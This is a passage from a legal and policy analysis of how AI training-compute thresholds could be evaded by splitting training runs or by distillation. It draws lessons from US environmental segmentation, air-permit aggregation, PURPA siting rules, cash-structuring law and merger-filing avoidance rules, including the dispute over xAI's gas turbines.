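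Training compute is more like carbon than traffic in this respect. A company that trains two unrelated models with 6×10^25 operations each does not get the capabilities of one model trained with 1.2×10^26. The two amounts should be added together only if both contribute to the same model, and in that case the right remedy is to treat the parts as one project. Cumulative assessment is better suited to separate models that affect each other's risks.

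### Segmentation in the United States

The main American law, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires federal agencies to prepare an impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The law sets no fixed size threshold, but dividing a project can still avoid the statement, because an agency that finds each part's effects insignificant can prepare a much shorter document instead. American lawyers call this segmentation. To detect it, courts ask whether each part has independent utility, meaning that it would serve a substantial purpose even if nobody built the others.

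In Delaware Riverkeeper Network v FERC (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington applied this test to a gas pipeline. The Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company was upgrading one line through Pennsylvania and New Jersey in four projects. FERC, the agency that licenses such pipelines, reviewed one project of about 40 miles by itself while another was under construction and the other two were awaiting approval. FERC argued that each project served different customers under separate contracts. The court accepted that commercial independence can matter, but found that the new sections formed a single pipeline within a few years and that the company could not show they were physically or functionally separate. It sent the decision back to FERC.

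Timing mattered to that result. In City of Boston Delegation v FERC (2018), the same court allowed separate reviews of upgrades to another pipeline system, partly because FERC had not been considering the upgrades at the same time. A company that can wait may therefore be able to have its projects reviewed separately. Waiting is harder for an AI developer than for a pipeline company, since a model released a year late may be out of date.

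Two changes in 2025 weakened the legal basis for the American rule. First, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations in which it had told agencies to consider "connected actions" in one statement. The appeals court had relied on those regulations. Their withdrawal, effective April 2025, left each agency to follow its own procedures.

Then in May the Supreme Court decided Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. An appeals court had faulted the responsible agency for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that an agency need not assess the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review, and that courts must defer substantially to the agency on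 how far its review should extend.

Seven County is mainly about cumulative and indirect effects. The oil wells and refineries were other companies' projects, and nobody claimed that the railway's backers had split up a larger project, so the decision doesn't overrule Delaware Riverkeeper. But a court must now give more weight to an agency's view of where a project ends, and has less written law to rely on if it disagrees. A legislature that wants American courts to add up the parts of a divided training run should put that rule in the statute, because judges are now less likely to create it themselves.

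### Whether a teacher and its student are one project

In Case C, the unreleased teacher took 2×10^26 operations and the released student 3×10^25. The English factors give mixed answers.

| Factor | Teacher and student in Case C |
|---|---|
| Common ownership | The same developer owns both, which points to one project. |
| Timing | This points to one project if the developer planned the student before it had finished the teacher. |
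| Functional interdependence | The developer could not have trained this student without the teacher, but the teacher needs nothing from the student. |
| Ability to stand alone | This depends on whether the teacher has any other substantial use. |

Ownership and timing are weak evidence here, because a laboratory owns all its models and usually works on several at once. The dependence goes only one way, as it does between a housing estate and a pumping station, so the last factor should decide the case.

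If the teacher's only real use is to train students, it resembles the bridge at Ashchurch, because nobody would use 2×10^26 operations to train it for any other reason. The teacher and student should then count as one project of at least 2.3×10^26 operations, and the developer should owe the full duties when it releases the student. But if the teacher also writes much of the developer's code, for example, it would have been worth training without the student, and the two are separate projects.

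A developer could try to exploit this by giving the teacher model a nominal second use. Separate contracts did not protect the pipeline company in Delaware Riverkeeper, which suggests that a legislature could require the teacher's other use to be substantial and measure it by output. If a teacher generated 2 trillion tokens of training data and 50 billion tokens for everything else, about 98% of its output went into other models, and it would be hard to call its other use substantial. Many teachers would still legitimately pass such a test, because a laboratory can find plenty of uses for a strong model.

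For those teachers, the law can borrow the other remedy. The regulator would screen any student whose teacher is above the threshold, and would impose the full duties only if the student had inherited dangerous capabilities. This costs the developer less than automatic coverage, and nobody has to estimate how much of the teacher's compute has passed to the student.

The EU's approach to Case C is harder to defend. The European Commission's guidelines define a model's lifecycle as broadly as the Court of Justice defines a project, yet they exclude the operations used to train the teacher and count only those the teacher uses to generate the student's training data. By the same logic, an assessment of the garden town would have to cover the traffic over the bridge but not the bridge itself.

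There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Many teacher models belong to other companies that do not publish their compute, so the student's developer may be unable to count it. Counting the teacher's compute would also exaggerate the importance of very small students. A model trained with 10^22 operations on this teacher's outputs would have a total 20,000 times its own compute, far more than even the highest estimates of what distillation saves. And the law already imposes duties for teachers that are on the market.

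Under the guidelines, if ten models start from one set of weights, the compute behind those weights already counts toward all ten. This weakens another objection to counting a teacher's compute toward its students, that the same 2×10^26 operations would count ten times if one teacher trained ten students.

The first and third reasons do not apply to Case C, where the developer knows exactly how much computation the teacher took and has not released it. The concern about small students does apply, but a minimum size would address it. New York's 2025 text covered distilled models only if their own computation cost more than $5 million, which is about 7×10^24 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. The student in Case C is four times that size. The Commission could therefore keep its exclusion for teachers that belong to someone else or have substantial other uses, and drop it when a developer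 builds a teacher solely to train a student above the minimum size.

Independent utility would be a poor test for Case A, though. The first two of the three runs each produce a working model that the developer could sell without going further, so a court that asked only whether each stage was useful by itself might find three projects. The EU and California avoid this by adding up the compute of successive stages, whether or not each one was useful by itself. Legislatures should keep that rule wherever one model inherits another's weights, and use the independence test for distillation, where the student model learns from the teacher model's outputs instead.

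## When several sites or successive changes are added together: air permits and small power plants

Courts rely largely on judgement to decide whether two building schemes are one project, and their decisions are hard to predict. American regulators of air pollution and small power plants have tried to replace some of that judgement with fixed distances and time periods. Their experience is most relevant to Case A, in which a developer trains one model in three consecutive runs.

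The US Clean Air Act imposes its strictest duties on "major" sources of pollution. According to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, against the AI company xAI, a gas-fired power plant is major if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, 10 tons of any one hazardous pollutant, or 25 tons of all hazardous pollutants together. Anyone who builds a major source needs a permit before construction starts and must fit the best available pollution controls. Total emissions depend on what counts as one source, so a company with four boilers that each emit 80 tons has either one major source of 320 tons or four minor ones.

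### What "adjacent" means

According to National Law Review's *EPA Promulgates Final Rule Source Determination Oil and Gas Operations*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines separate equipment into one source only if it belongs to the same industrial group, is under the control of the same person or company, and stands on contiguous or adjacent land. A steelworks and the bakery next door are separate sources even if one person owns both, and so are two neighbouring steelworks with unrelated owners.

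The condition about land is awkward for oil and gas companies, whose equipment is often scattered over a wide area. Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed sulphur compounds from natural gas, and the wells that supplied it were spread over about 43 square miles. According to Justia's *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2012), the plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year, the threshold for a major source's operating permit. Each well could emit less than that, as could each flare, where the company burned off gas. The nearest flare was about half a mile from the plant. The EPA decided that the wells, flares and plant were a single source because they worked together, and their combined emissions exceeded the threshold.

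In *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that decision by two votes to one. The majority held that "adjacent" refers to physical closeness, so the EPA could not apply it to equipment that was related only in function. The judges relied on the dictionary, the word's history and earlier cases, and gave no weight to the EPA's own reading, as the law firm Liskow notes. They sent the case back for the EPA to decide whether the sites were close enough, but did not say how close they had to be.

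English planning courts treat functional interdependence as a sign that two developments are one project. The EPA relied on much the same idea but lost in court because its regulation used the word "adjacent," which refers to distance. A legislature that wants functional links to count should write them into the rule.

The ruling also left companies subject to different rules in different states. Bumpers and Williams (2013), in *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA*, reported that the EPA did not intend to apply the ruling outside the four states the Sixth Circuit covers. Both are lawyers at a firm that represents energy companies, and they called the decision "encouraging" for developers.

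The EPA's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2016) was a compromise. Onshore oil and gas sites now count as adjacent if their centres are within a quarter of a mile of each other and they share equipment such as storage tanks. According to Pillsbury's *EPA Charts Middle Path*, the EPA had considered deciding case by case whether sites were functionally related, but dropped the idea. Under the final rule, Summit's flares would not count toward the plant's total, because even the nearest was twice the permitted distance away.

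A company can now tell from a map and an equipment list whether its sites count together. It can also keep them from being counted together by building a second tank, or by putting the next site 500 yards away instead of 400. Whether companies will do this depends on how much they save, and federal energy regulators had already seen developers do it.

### The one-mile rule for small power plants

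PURPA, a 1978 law, requires American electric utilities to buy power from small renewable plants with a capacity of up to 80 megawatts. According to Project Finance's *PURPA overhauled*, that total includes any affiliated equipment that uses the same energy source at the same "site". Congress left the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to define "site". A developer that goes over 80 megawatts loses a benefit instead of taking on a duty, but it has the same reason to divide its project.

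FERC originally treated equipment as being at the same site only if it was within a mile. Suppose a developer has room for 240 megawatts of wind turbines along a ridge. Together they would form one plant three times too large to qualify, but the developer could build three groups of 80 megawatts with gaps of 1.1 miles, and each group would qualify. The only extra cost would be some cable and a little unused land. In the earlier inequality, D is small and F is zero.

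In 2012 a landowner challenged two wind projects of this kind. They fed into the same substation, but their turbines were more than a mile apart, as North American Windpower's *FERC Confirms ‘One-Mile Rule’ For Wind Energy Generating Facilities* reported. The landowner wanted a hearing to show that the projects were one plant. FERC refused because its rule was a safe harbour, not a rebuttable presumption, according to Stoel Rives' *Energy Law Alert*. A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its condition, whatever else the evidence shows. Under a rebuttable presumption, the landowner would have had to prove that the projects were one plant, but could have used the shared substation as evidence.

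FERC made this choice because Congress wanted to encourage small renewable plants, and a developer that cannot be sure of qualifying will struggle to borrow money. A hearing would also have delayed the project substantially. But utilities kept complaining that developers were splitting large projects and placing the pieces just over a mile apart, and in Order 872 FERC (2020) replaced the single distance threshold with two.

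| Distance between affiliated plants | Treatment under Order 872 |
|---|---|
| One mile or less | Same site; no evidence can change this |
| More than one mile but less than ten | Presumed to be separate sites, but an opponent can prove otherwise |
| Ten miles or more | Separate sites; no evidence can change this |

An opponent who challenges plants in the middle band can point to shared control systems, a common connection to the grid, joint financing, sales to the same utility, or construction by the same company within 12 months. Developers can preempt a challenge by giving their own evidence when they certify the plant, as Taft's *Revision of PURPA Regulations in FERC Order 872* explains.

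The developer on the ridge can still leave gaps of 1.1 miles, but now risks losing its status if a utility examines its contracts. To avoid that risk, it would need three locations ten miles apart, probably with three grid connections. The new rule makes splitting a project either more expensive or less certain to work, while plants that really are independent are still presumed separate.

Environmental groups objected that the change had little to do with the meaning of "site". The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Petitioners' Opening Brief* argued that FERC had designed the ten-mile rule to disqualify more plants. The objection resembles the one that defeated the EPA in Summit. It has some force, since few people would say that two solar farms nine miles apart were at the same site. A federal appeals court still upheld the definition in 2023, though it faulted FERC for not studying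 the order's environmental effects. Congress had expressly left the definition to FERC, whereas the EPA was trying to reinterpret a word it had already chosen itself.

### Changes at one plant over several years

A factory can also grow past a threshold in steps. An existing major source needs a new permit for a change that adds a significant amount of pollution. Suppose the threshold is 40 tons a year, and the owner adds three production lines that each emit 15 tons a year. The lines add 45 tons in total, but none of them needs a permit if each counts as a separate change.

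Under a policy that the EPA adopted in 2009, permitting authorities add such changes together when they are "substantially related". The agency proposed in 2010 to revoke the policy but confirmed it in 2018. According to the EPA's *Fact Sheet NSR Project Aggregation* (2018), an owner need not combine changes merely because they happen at the same time or because both support the plant's basic purpose. If supporting that purpose were enough, almost every change at a paper mill would be related to the others, because they all help to make paper.

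The link between changes has to be technical or economic. ArentFox Schiff's *EPA Completes Reconsideration of “Project Aggregation” Final Action* gives the example of a company that adds three production lines in phases as part of one capital improvement. If the lines share a budget and none would be profitable without the others, their emissions should be counted together.

The EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are not substantially related. Companies plan and fund investments in cycles, so a change four years later probably belongs to a different plan. Evidence in a particular case can overcome the presumption. If a company's directors approved a five-year expansion in 2026, with one line to open in 2027 and another in 2031, the gap would be little evidence that the lines were separate projects. According to Williams Mullen's *EPA Takes Final Action Project Aggregation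 Policy Under Clean Air Act*, the EPA declined to set a firm rule because it considers the question too dependent on the facts.

### Limits that keep a plant small

The Clean Air Act thresholds apply to what a plant could emit as well as to what it does emit. A plant's "potential to emit" is the most it could release if it ran at full capacity all year, unless a legally enforceable limit prevents this. A turbine that emits 0.05 tons an hour has a potential of

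0.05 × 8,760 = 438 tons a year,

which makes it a major source even if the owner means to run it only on hot afternoons. The owner can accept a permit that allows only 4,000 hours a year. The potential then falls to 200 tons, and the turbine lawfully counts as minor. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source.

An owner might abuse this arrangement by accepting the limit only to start building sooner. In 1989 guidance, the EPA called such permits shams and said it would treat the plant as major from the beginning. It looks for signs that the owner never expected to stay within the limit, such as a loan application based on higher output, sales forecasts that the plant could not meet in its permitted hours, or an application for a major permit soon after the minor one. The EPA also prefers limits on hours, fuel or production to a promise only to keep emissions below a certain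 tonnage, because an inspector can check a fuel bill more easily than a year's emissions.

A separate rule covers owners who honestly change their minds. If a plant becomes major because its owner later gets the limit relaxed, the owner must go through the full review as though construction had not yet begun. Nobody has to prove what the owner originally intended. An owner can therefore delay pollution controls by starting under a low limit and raising it later, but cannot avoid them permanently.

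### The gas turbines at xAI's data centres

xAI has relied on a different way of staying out of the count. To power the data centres where it trains and runs its models, it brought in gas turbines on trailers and treated them as temporary. At its first site in Memphis, Tennessee, it had 16 turbines by August 2024 and 35 by the end of March 2025, according to the NAACP, and had applied for no air permits before it began running them.

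*Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), a complaint to the Shelby County Health Department, quotes a source close to xAI who said the site could run its turbines "by right for 364 days". The department later relied on a federal exemption for "nonroad" engines, a class that includes portable generators. A portable generator loses the exemption and becomes a stationary engine if it "is used or will be used" in one place for 12 months or longer, according to the regulation as reproduced on FindLaw.

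The EPA wrote that exemption so that operators cannot extend it by replacing each machine just before its year is up. Under the agency's *What definitions apply to this part* (2011), the time an engine spends at a location also counts toward the limit for any replacement that does the same job there. An operator that swapped its generators every 11 months would still reach the limit in the twelfth month.

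In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines, which limits the site to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The department classed the site as a new minor source and did not count the earlier turbines. The NAACP (2025) appealed, arguing in part that the site was already running and polluting, so the 15 turbines were a major change to an existing source.

No one has resolved that argument. xAI removed its unpermitted turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*, and *Primary documents*, an anonymous compilation, lists a 6–1 vote by the county's air pollution board to dismiss the appeal as moot. By then the site had run on unpermitted turbines for about a year.

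The second dispute, in Southaven, Mississippi, has gone further. xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed turbines there in batches, reaching three in August 2025, 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January. The NAACP estimates that the 27 could together emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major source. That averages about 63 tons each, so a regulator who considered each turbine separately might have classed them all as minor sources.

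xAI did not have to argue that the turbines were separate sources. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told it in July 2025 that they needed no permits, because each would stay on a trailer and remain for less than 12 months. If every turbine is exempt, there is nothing to add up. The NAACP replied that federal standards treat a turbine as stationary when it does not move while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle, and that Mississippi's rules contain no exemption for temporary use.

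On 30 October 2026 a federal judge, Debra Brown, refused to dismiss the case. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she held that the plant was not a mobile source. The state had clearly told xAI that it thought the plant was one, but she said the state's view did not bind the court. She has not yet ruled on penalties, which can reach $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has not commented publicly on the ruling.

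Wind developers in 2012 could rely on the one-mile rule because FERC had put it in a regulation. xAI relied on a letter from an official, which gave it much weaker protection. An AI regulator that wants to offer developers certainty will need the legal power to do so, or a court may later disregard its assurances.

The dispute also suggests how much extra pollution such an exemption can allow. After work on the site had begun, MZX Tech obtained a permit for a separate, permanent plant with 41 turbines. That plant may emit 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and can generate 1,200 megawatts, compared with 495 megawatts from the 27 unpermitted turbines. The NAACP estimates that the unpermitted plant could emit nearly ten times as much per megawatt. The unpermitted plant kept growing, and emails from regulators showed that xAI had installed 59 unpermitted turbines for the data centre (Stanciuc,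 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).

### Why Case A should follow the weights

EU and Californian law already add together the three runs in Case A. A legislature writing a new rule would be mistaken to copy the EPA's three-year presumption as well, perhaps by counting all the large runs a developer has completed in the past three years.

The EPA uses the time between two changes at a factory because it has no better way to judge whether they belong to one plan. The answer depends on budgets and intentions, and a long gap is some evidence that the changes are separate. The link between training runs is more definite, because a run that continues from earlier weights starts with everything the model has already learned, whether or not the developer planned this. The link also does not weaken with time, since a saved copy of the weights does not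 change.

The table compares a three-year window with a rule that counts all the computation behind a model's weights. The threshold is 10^26 operations.

| Facts | Total within three years | Total behind the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs of 4×10^25 within one year, each continuing from the last | 1.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 |
| The same three runs, with the first ending 37 months before the third | 8×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 |
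| Two unrelated models trained from scratch in the same month, 6×10^25 each | 1.2×10^26 | 6×10^25 for each model |
| One base model of 6×10^25, then three separate versions with 3×10^25 added to each | 1.5×10^26 | 9×10^25 for each version |

The window exempts the second developer's model from the duties even though it took as much computation as the first. It also subjects two developers to the duties although neither has a model above the threshold. A shorter window would catch fewer unrelated models but would be easier to evade by waiting. With a one-year window, the developer in Case A could escape by spreading its runs over 13 months, which is not much longer than some developers would take anyway.

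A rule that adds training runs together could reasonably stop counting old computation after a certain time. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, three years of progress multiplies efficiency by 6^3, or 216. A run of 4×10^25 operations from three years ago would then contribute about as much as 1.9×10^23 operations do today, and counting it in full would exaggerate the new model's capability.

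But the developer can correct this exaggeration itself. If the old weights are worth so little, it can discard them and start again from random ones, which resets its count to zero. If it keeps them, it presumably thinks they would be expensive to replace. A developer can escape a time limit just by waiting, but to escape a count based on weights it has to give up what the earlier training achieved.

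Some links between training runs are less clear than one run continuing from another's saved weights. A developer might copy a small part of one model into another, or train a new model on an old one's outputs. The law could handle these cases with three bands like FERC's. Runs that share weights would count together regardless of what the developer said about them, as plants within a mile of each other do. Runs that share neither weights nor generated data would be separate, even if they were close in time. In between, the law could presume that runs were separate but let the regulator show otherwise, for example by proving that the old model had no substantial use other than training the new one.

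### What a declared cap would add

Counting by weights gives the right total for Case A once all three runs are finished. It is less useful for determining when the duties begin, which in California can depend on what the developer intended during the first run.

Applying potential to emit directly to AI would not solve this. At the rated speed Heim and Koessler give, 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips could perform about 2×10^26 operations in a year. Any company that owned them would be over the threshold, even if it trained dozens of small models or did no training at all.

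The enforceable limit is the more useful part of the EPA's system. Before a large run, a developer that wanted to stay outside the duties would declare a limit on the total operations used to train the model and anything it later trained from the same weights. Suppose the developer in Case A declares 9×10^25 operations. It could finish two runs, totalling 8×10^25, but would exceed the limit a quarter of the way through the third. To continue, it would have to ask the regulator to lift the limit and meet the full duties before it resumed training. The regulator would only need to compare the total with the declared limit, without having to prove what the developer intended.

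The EPA's approach to sham limits would cover a developer that never meant to keep to its cap. If the developer had reserved enough hardware for 1.2×10^26 operations, or promised investors a model of that size, the regulator could ignore the cap and apply the duties from the first run. The EPA prefers limits that an inspector can check, so the developer could also state its cap in chip-hours, which would appear on a cloud company's bills.

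A cap would burden honest developers, who often train in stages because they do not know in advance how much training they will do. That is a reason to make caps easy to raise and to require them only for large runs, say above 3×10^25 operations. A developer whose early results were unexpectedly good would lose some time to a safety assessment, but it would have had to do the same work if it had planned a large model from the start.

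## When dividing payments or purchases is itself an offence: cash reports and merger filings

When a rule sets a fixed distance or time period, a company knows exactly how far apart to build or how long to wait to avoid it. Financial regulators face the same problem and add a second rule that depends on purpose. In the United States, a bank customer who divides a cash payment to avoid a report commits a crime. If two companies divide a merger to avoid a filing, the authorities ignore the division and apply the law to the whole deal. Both rules require proof of why the payment or merger was divided.

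### The $10,000 cash report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. A bank must also add up the cash transactions it knows one person made at any of its branches in a single business day. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 at another branch in the afternoon therefore triggers a report.

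The count starts again each day, so a customer with $24,000 could deposit $8,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the bank would have nothing to report. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the offence of structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, section 5324 of title 31, forbids anyone to divide a cash transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, even if the money is lawful. A shopkeeper who spreads $24,000 over three days to prevent a report commits a crime, though the bank statement may look the same as that of a shopkeeper who lawfully deposits $8,000 of takings every evening.

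The $10,000 threshold has not risen with inflation. It is worth only about $1,200 in 1970 money, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025), so it now covers payments that are much smaller in real terms. By contrast, a fixed compute threshold becomes looser over time, because better algorithms let more capable models stay below it.

Congress and the Treasury have both considered raising the threshold. The House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise it to $30,000 and update it every five years. The committee approved the bill in January by 30 votes to 24, according to the community bankers' association ICBA (2026). *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that the Treasury might raise the threshold but had left an increase out of a related rule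 proposal. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was still considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

The Treasury can also lower the threshold in a particular area to prevent evasion. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* describes an order requiring certain money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. An earlier order set the threshold at $200. Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) reported that the $1,000 threshold applied to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico.

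### What a customer has to know

In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He returned with a bag of cash and learned that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino lent him a limousine, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for $9,500 each. The trial judge told the jury that Ratzlaf could be guilty even if he had not known that structuring was illegal, and the jury convicted him.

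In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), five of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse the conviction. The penalty clause at the time applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law, which the majority took to mean someone who knew that structuring was a crime. The government had argued that nobody structures cash innocently, and Justice Ginsburg responded with examples of people who might. A business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the chance of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. She also cited an 1873 decision in which the Court had said that a man who owed $20 could lawfully write two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty.

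In each of the cash examples, the customer wants to prevent a report, but for reasons that have little to do with the crimes that worried Congress. The four dissenting justices thought the intent to prevent a report was enough to convict. Anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the bank must report and is trying to stop it, so the dissenters saw no need to protect people who did not know that structuring was itself an offence. Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had taken the same view. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* traces the disagreement to a single 1993 case.

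Congress sided with the dissent in September 1994, eight months after the ruling, by giving the structuring section its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must now prove that the customer structured a transaction, knew that banks must report large cash transactions, and intended to prevent a report.

For AI, intent would be the difficult element to prove. Knowledge of the law would rarely be in dispute, because a developer that can pay for 10^26 operations of computing has lawyers who know where the threshold is.

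### Seizures from people with lawful income

The government can also confiscate structured money in a civil case, without convicting anyone. In fiscal years 2012 to 2015, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators pursued civil forfeiture of $130.6 million, mainly for structuring. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined their methods in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017).

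The auditors drew a random sample of 306 investigations from a population of 431 and dropped five that did not fit. In 278 of the remaining 301, they could tell where the money came from.

| Finding | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Illegal source, or a link to another illegal activity | 26 |
| Lawful source, but the IRS identified a tax violation | 21 |
| Lawful source and no other offence found | 231 |

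The owners in the last group lost $17.1 million. Most of the people with lawful money ran cash-heavy businesses, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Only one of them took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of deposits. Of the 235 sets of documents that the auditors could check, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. But 29% also included transactions above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would be expected to avoid making.

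The investigators usually interviewed the owner only after taking the money. In 141 of 229 interviews, the owner both knew that large transactions required some kind of form and admitted staying below the limit. In the other 88, or 38%, the interview did not establish both points. Some of those owners may have been lying, but a suspicious pattern alone did not prove intent. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash the business could handle at once. In 43 of those cases, TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation.

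The IRS correctly replied that the law does not require the money to have an illegal source. The 141 admissions suggest that most of the people interviewed had done what Congress prohibited. The audit is therefore stronger evidence of an overly broad offence than of investigators picking the wrong people. The agencies also had a financial reason to enforce the law. They had shared $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited by September 2015 with state, local and other federal agencies.

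In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing money from legal sources in structuring cases, except in unusual circumstances. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014, the last year before the change, to 22 in fiscal 2015. Money Laundering News (2017) reported on a bipartisan bill to put a similar limit into law, and Congress enacted such a limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to conceal another offence. The owner can also get a prompt court hearing.

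The reform limited what the IRS can seize but did not change the crime itself. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that it would continue to defend the structuring laws while following the narrower priorities it had adopted in 2015. Convictions now seem rare. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists four under the section for fiscal 2026, though that count may not cover the full year.

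### Adding up purchases before a merger

Merger law starts with aggregation rules that do not depend on the buyer's purpose. In the United States, a buyer that acquires more shares in a company must count the shares it already holds. It must also count assets it bought from the same seller in the previous 180 days, unless an earlier filing covered them. Shares count for as long as the buyer keeps them, and a similar rule for AI would count earlier computation for as long as the developer kept using the resulting weights.

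Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation treats two or more transactions between the same parties within two years as a single merger, which arises on the date of the last one. Under the EU's main test, at least two of the companies involved must each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Suppose a large company buys three divisions from the same seller, each with €90 million of turnover there. No division reaches €250 million by itself, but if all three sales take place within two years, their combined turnover of €270 million counts. The European Commission then reviews all three sales and does not have to ask why the parties divided them.

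A buyer can still wait until the two years are over. The rule also does not cover a company that buys one small rival after another from different owners.

### Disregarding a device

Rule 801.90 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), covers arrangements that the aggregation rules miss. Under it, the American authorities disregard any device that the parties used "for the purpose of avoiding" a filing and apply the law to the substance of the transaction.

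The law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reviews the few cases in which US antitrust agencies have used the rule against structuring deals to avoid a merger filing. In the 1980s, investors had to file once their shares in a company were worth $15 million, and the filing would alert the company. To keep their purchases quiet, some investors had an investment bank buy some of the shares and arranged for it to transfer them later. The government argued that the bank was only an agent, so its shares counted toward the investor's total. All the investors settled, including Donald Trump, who agreed to pay $750,000.

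In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in an American company, Koppers, just below the same threshold. A new partnership then bought more. Beazer and two financial institutions had set it up so that nobody held half of it, which meant it did not have to file. Beazer later bought the institutions' shares on terms agreed in advance. It paid $760,000 to settle the case.

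The most elaborate scheme came in March 2016, when Toshiba needed to sell its medical equipment business before its financial year ended and had no time to wait for clearance. It sold all the voting shares to a specially created company for $900. Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and a set of options, and took control in December, after filing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated the March deal as a sale to Canon, because the special company would later hand over its shares for a fixed fee and so had no reason to care how the business performed. Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty.

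The FTC did not accept the companies' genuine commercial reason for hurrying as a defence. It asks whether the benefit that motivated the structure "result[s] from avoiding or delaying filing", and Toshiba got its money in time only because nobody had filed. A structure that saved tax for reasons unrelated to the filing would be acceptable, even if it also made a filing unnecessary.

The FTC has not always applied such a strict test. An informal interpretation on its website concerns an investor who planned to transfer shares to a trust, which would help with estate planning and keep the investor's other holdings out of the merger form. Under the interpretation, the reasons are irrelevant so long as the structure is not a sham. But FTC staff have become stricter about special dividends, which can take cash out of a company before its sale and so reduce the price. The FTC's *Seeing the Whole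 Picture on Avoidance Devices* withdrew 2003 advice that such a dividend could never be an avoidance device.

Under Rule 801.90, someone who buys shares for less than the threshold and stops there breaks no filing rule, even if they chose the amount to avoid a review, because the substance of the purchase matches its form. Some of the mergers that cluster just below the threshold may therefore be lawful, if their stated prices are real.

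A dispute about AI chips tests the same limit. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a smaller chip designer, and hired many of Groq's key employees. Neither the licence nor the hiring required a filing. In March 2026 two senators suggested that the arrangement might be an avoidance device. HSF Kramer, a firm that advises merging companies, disagrees on the grounds that Groq still operates, can license its technology to others, and will not be acquired by Nvidia in a later step. The firm has an interest in a narrow rule, but its argument fits the past cases, in all of which the buyer ended up owning what it had avoided declaring.

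### Punishing the division or ignoring it

The two regimes differ partly in who has the duty to file. The bank must file the cash report, but the customer divides the money. Treating three deposits at three banks as one would achieve little, because each bank would know only about its own. Congress therefore had to act against the customer. In a merger, the companies that divide the deal are also the ones required to file, and they know all the facts.

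Compute thresholds resemble merger filings in this respect. The developer owes the duties and knows how much computation it has used, so a law can disregard any splitting of the training run and hold the developer to those duties. A separate offence of splitting would make more sense if the law required cloud companies to report large training runs, because a customer could divide its work among several providers, each of which would see only its own part.

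The methods also differ in how much harm a mistake does. If investigators misjudge why a shopkeeper made three deposits, the shopkeeper may lose money or face prosecution. If an AI regulator wrongly decides that a developer divided its training to avoid the threshold, the harm is much smaller, because the developer has to meet duties designed for a model of the size it actually trained.

But ignoring the division does little to deter developers if it is the only consequence. In the earlier example, the duties cost $6 million, dividing the work costs $1 million, and the regulator detects 10% of cases. For the developer to lose by dividing, the cost of being caught must exceed

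(6 − 1) / 0.1 = $50 million.

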